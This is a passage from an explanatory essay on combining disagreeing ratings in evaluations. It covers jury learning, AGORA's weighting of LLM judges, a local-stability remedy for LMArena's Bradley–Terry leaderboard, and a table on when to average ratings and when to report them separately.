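Like AGORA, jury learning reduces the ratings to one verdict, but a person decides who sits on the jury, whereas AGORA gives more weight to judges that agree with the rest of the panel. Gordon and colleagues argue that ordinary training also determines whose ratings count, without anyone noticing. They calculate that the raters behind their dataset were 74% White, although nobody had decided on that makeup.

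An openly stated choice of jury is easier to criticise, but also easier to abuse. A platform that wanted to remove fewer comments could keep changing the jury until fewer were removed, and counterfactual juries would show which changes to try first.

### A leaderboard that hides a faction

Rankings can hide disagreement as thoroughly as averages do. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows this for LMArena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models. LMArena uses a Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into a single ranking.

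In their example, 60% of users rank six models in the order *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*, *f*, and the other 40% rank them in the reverse order. The Bradley–Terry ranking follows the majority, so someone in the minority who tries the top three models on the leaderboard will find only the three they like least.

Haghtalab and colleagues then construct a second population in which every pair of models gets the same 60–40 result, but tastes are more mixed. Half of these users like *a* best, 30% like *b* and 20% like *c*, so the top three include everyone's favourite. The two populations produce the same ranking because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the pairwise results, which don't show whether the same 40% of users lose every time.

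The proposed remedy is a condition called local stability. A top *k* meets it if no more than 1/*k* of users prefer any one model outside the group to every model in it. In the first population, 40% of users prefer *f* to each of *a*, *b* and *c*. That is more than a third, so those three fail as a top three, while *a*, *b* and *f* pass. The condition protects a faction only if it makes up more than 1/*k* of users. If the minority were 30%, the original top three would pass, but *f* would have to appear in the top four.

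Haghtalab and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on LMArena data, with 20 models and users whose preferences differed by type of task. The Bradley–Terry ranking violated the condition for the top four and top five when users with similar tasks had very similar tastes, and for the top five when their tastes varied somewhat more. The proposed methods satisfied it in every case. Because the users were simulated, the result doesn't show how many real users LMArena's ranking serves poorly.

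The method needs more from each user than LMArena normally collects. To guarantee approximate stability for the top *k*, it needs somewhat more than *k* comparisons per user, and it has to choose the pairs based on earlier answers, so it can't use existing votes. The resulting ranking is also easy to misread. Model *f* can come third even though 60% of users like it least, so third place doesn't mean it is the third-best model for a typical user.

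### When to combine and when to report

The case for estimating a single quality score is strongest when judges are trying to apply the same standard and differ only in severity, how much of the scale they use, or random error. When they disagree about the standard itself, the case for reporting their views separately is strongest. An evaluator can look for signs of either kind of disagreement.

| Why the ratings differ | What the evaluator would see | What to do |
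|---|---|---|
| Random error | The same judge changes its rating from run to run | Average several runs |
| Severity or use of the range | Judges rank the items alike but give different scores | Standardise the scores or fit thresholds |
| Different ideas of the construct | Judges keep ranking certain items differently, run after run | Report each view, or choose one openly |
| Several reasonable ratings | Raters' response sets overlap | Report how many raters accept each rating |

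This requires more data than most evaluations collect. Judges have to rate many of the same items, rate some of them more than once, and sometimes give response sets as well as single ratings.

A disagreement that persists from run to run may not be worth preserving. Cohere's Command A consistently disagreed with two other judges about refusals, apparently because it had read the scale backwards. AGORA would rightly give it almost no weight. Thai examiner A also disagreed with two colleagues on one question, but had a reason that an experienced lawyer might accept. Given only the ratings for that question, AGORA would treat the examiner much the same way. Someone has to read the disputed answers and the reasons for the ratings to tell the two cases apart.

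A platform that reports raters' views separately must still decide whether to remove a comment that 40% of them call toxic. A rule such as "remove anything that at least 40% of raters call toxic" turns the distribution back into a yes or no, but the platform can change that rule later, or apply a different one to comments about a particular group, without collecting the ratings again. If it had kept only an estimate of each comment's toxicity, it could move the cut-off but couldn't recover whose objections had been discounted.

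An evaluator can also combine the two approaches by averaging each judge's repeated runs, correcting for severity using items where the judges agree on the standard, and then examining the remaining disagreement. For the Thai examination, the evaluator would estimate examiner A's severity from the 12 undisputed answers only, so that the correction doesn't hide the dispute about the citation.
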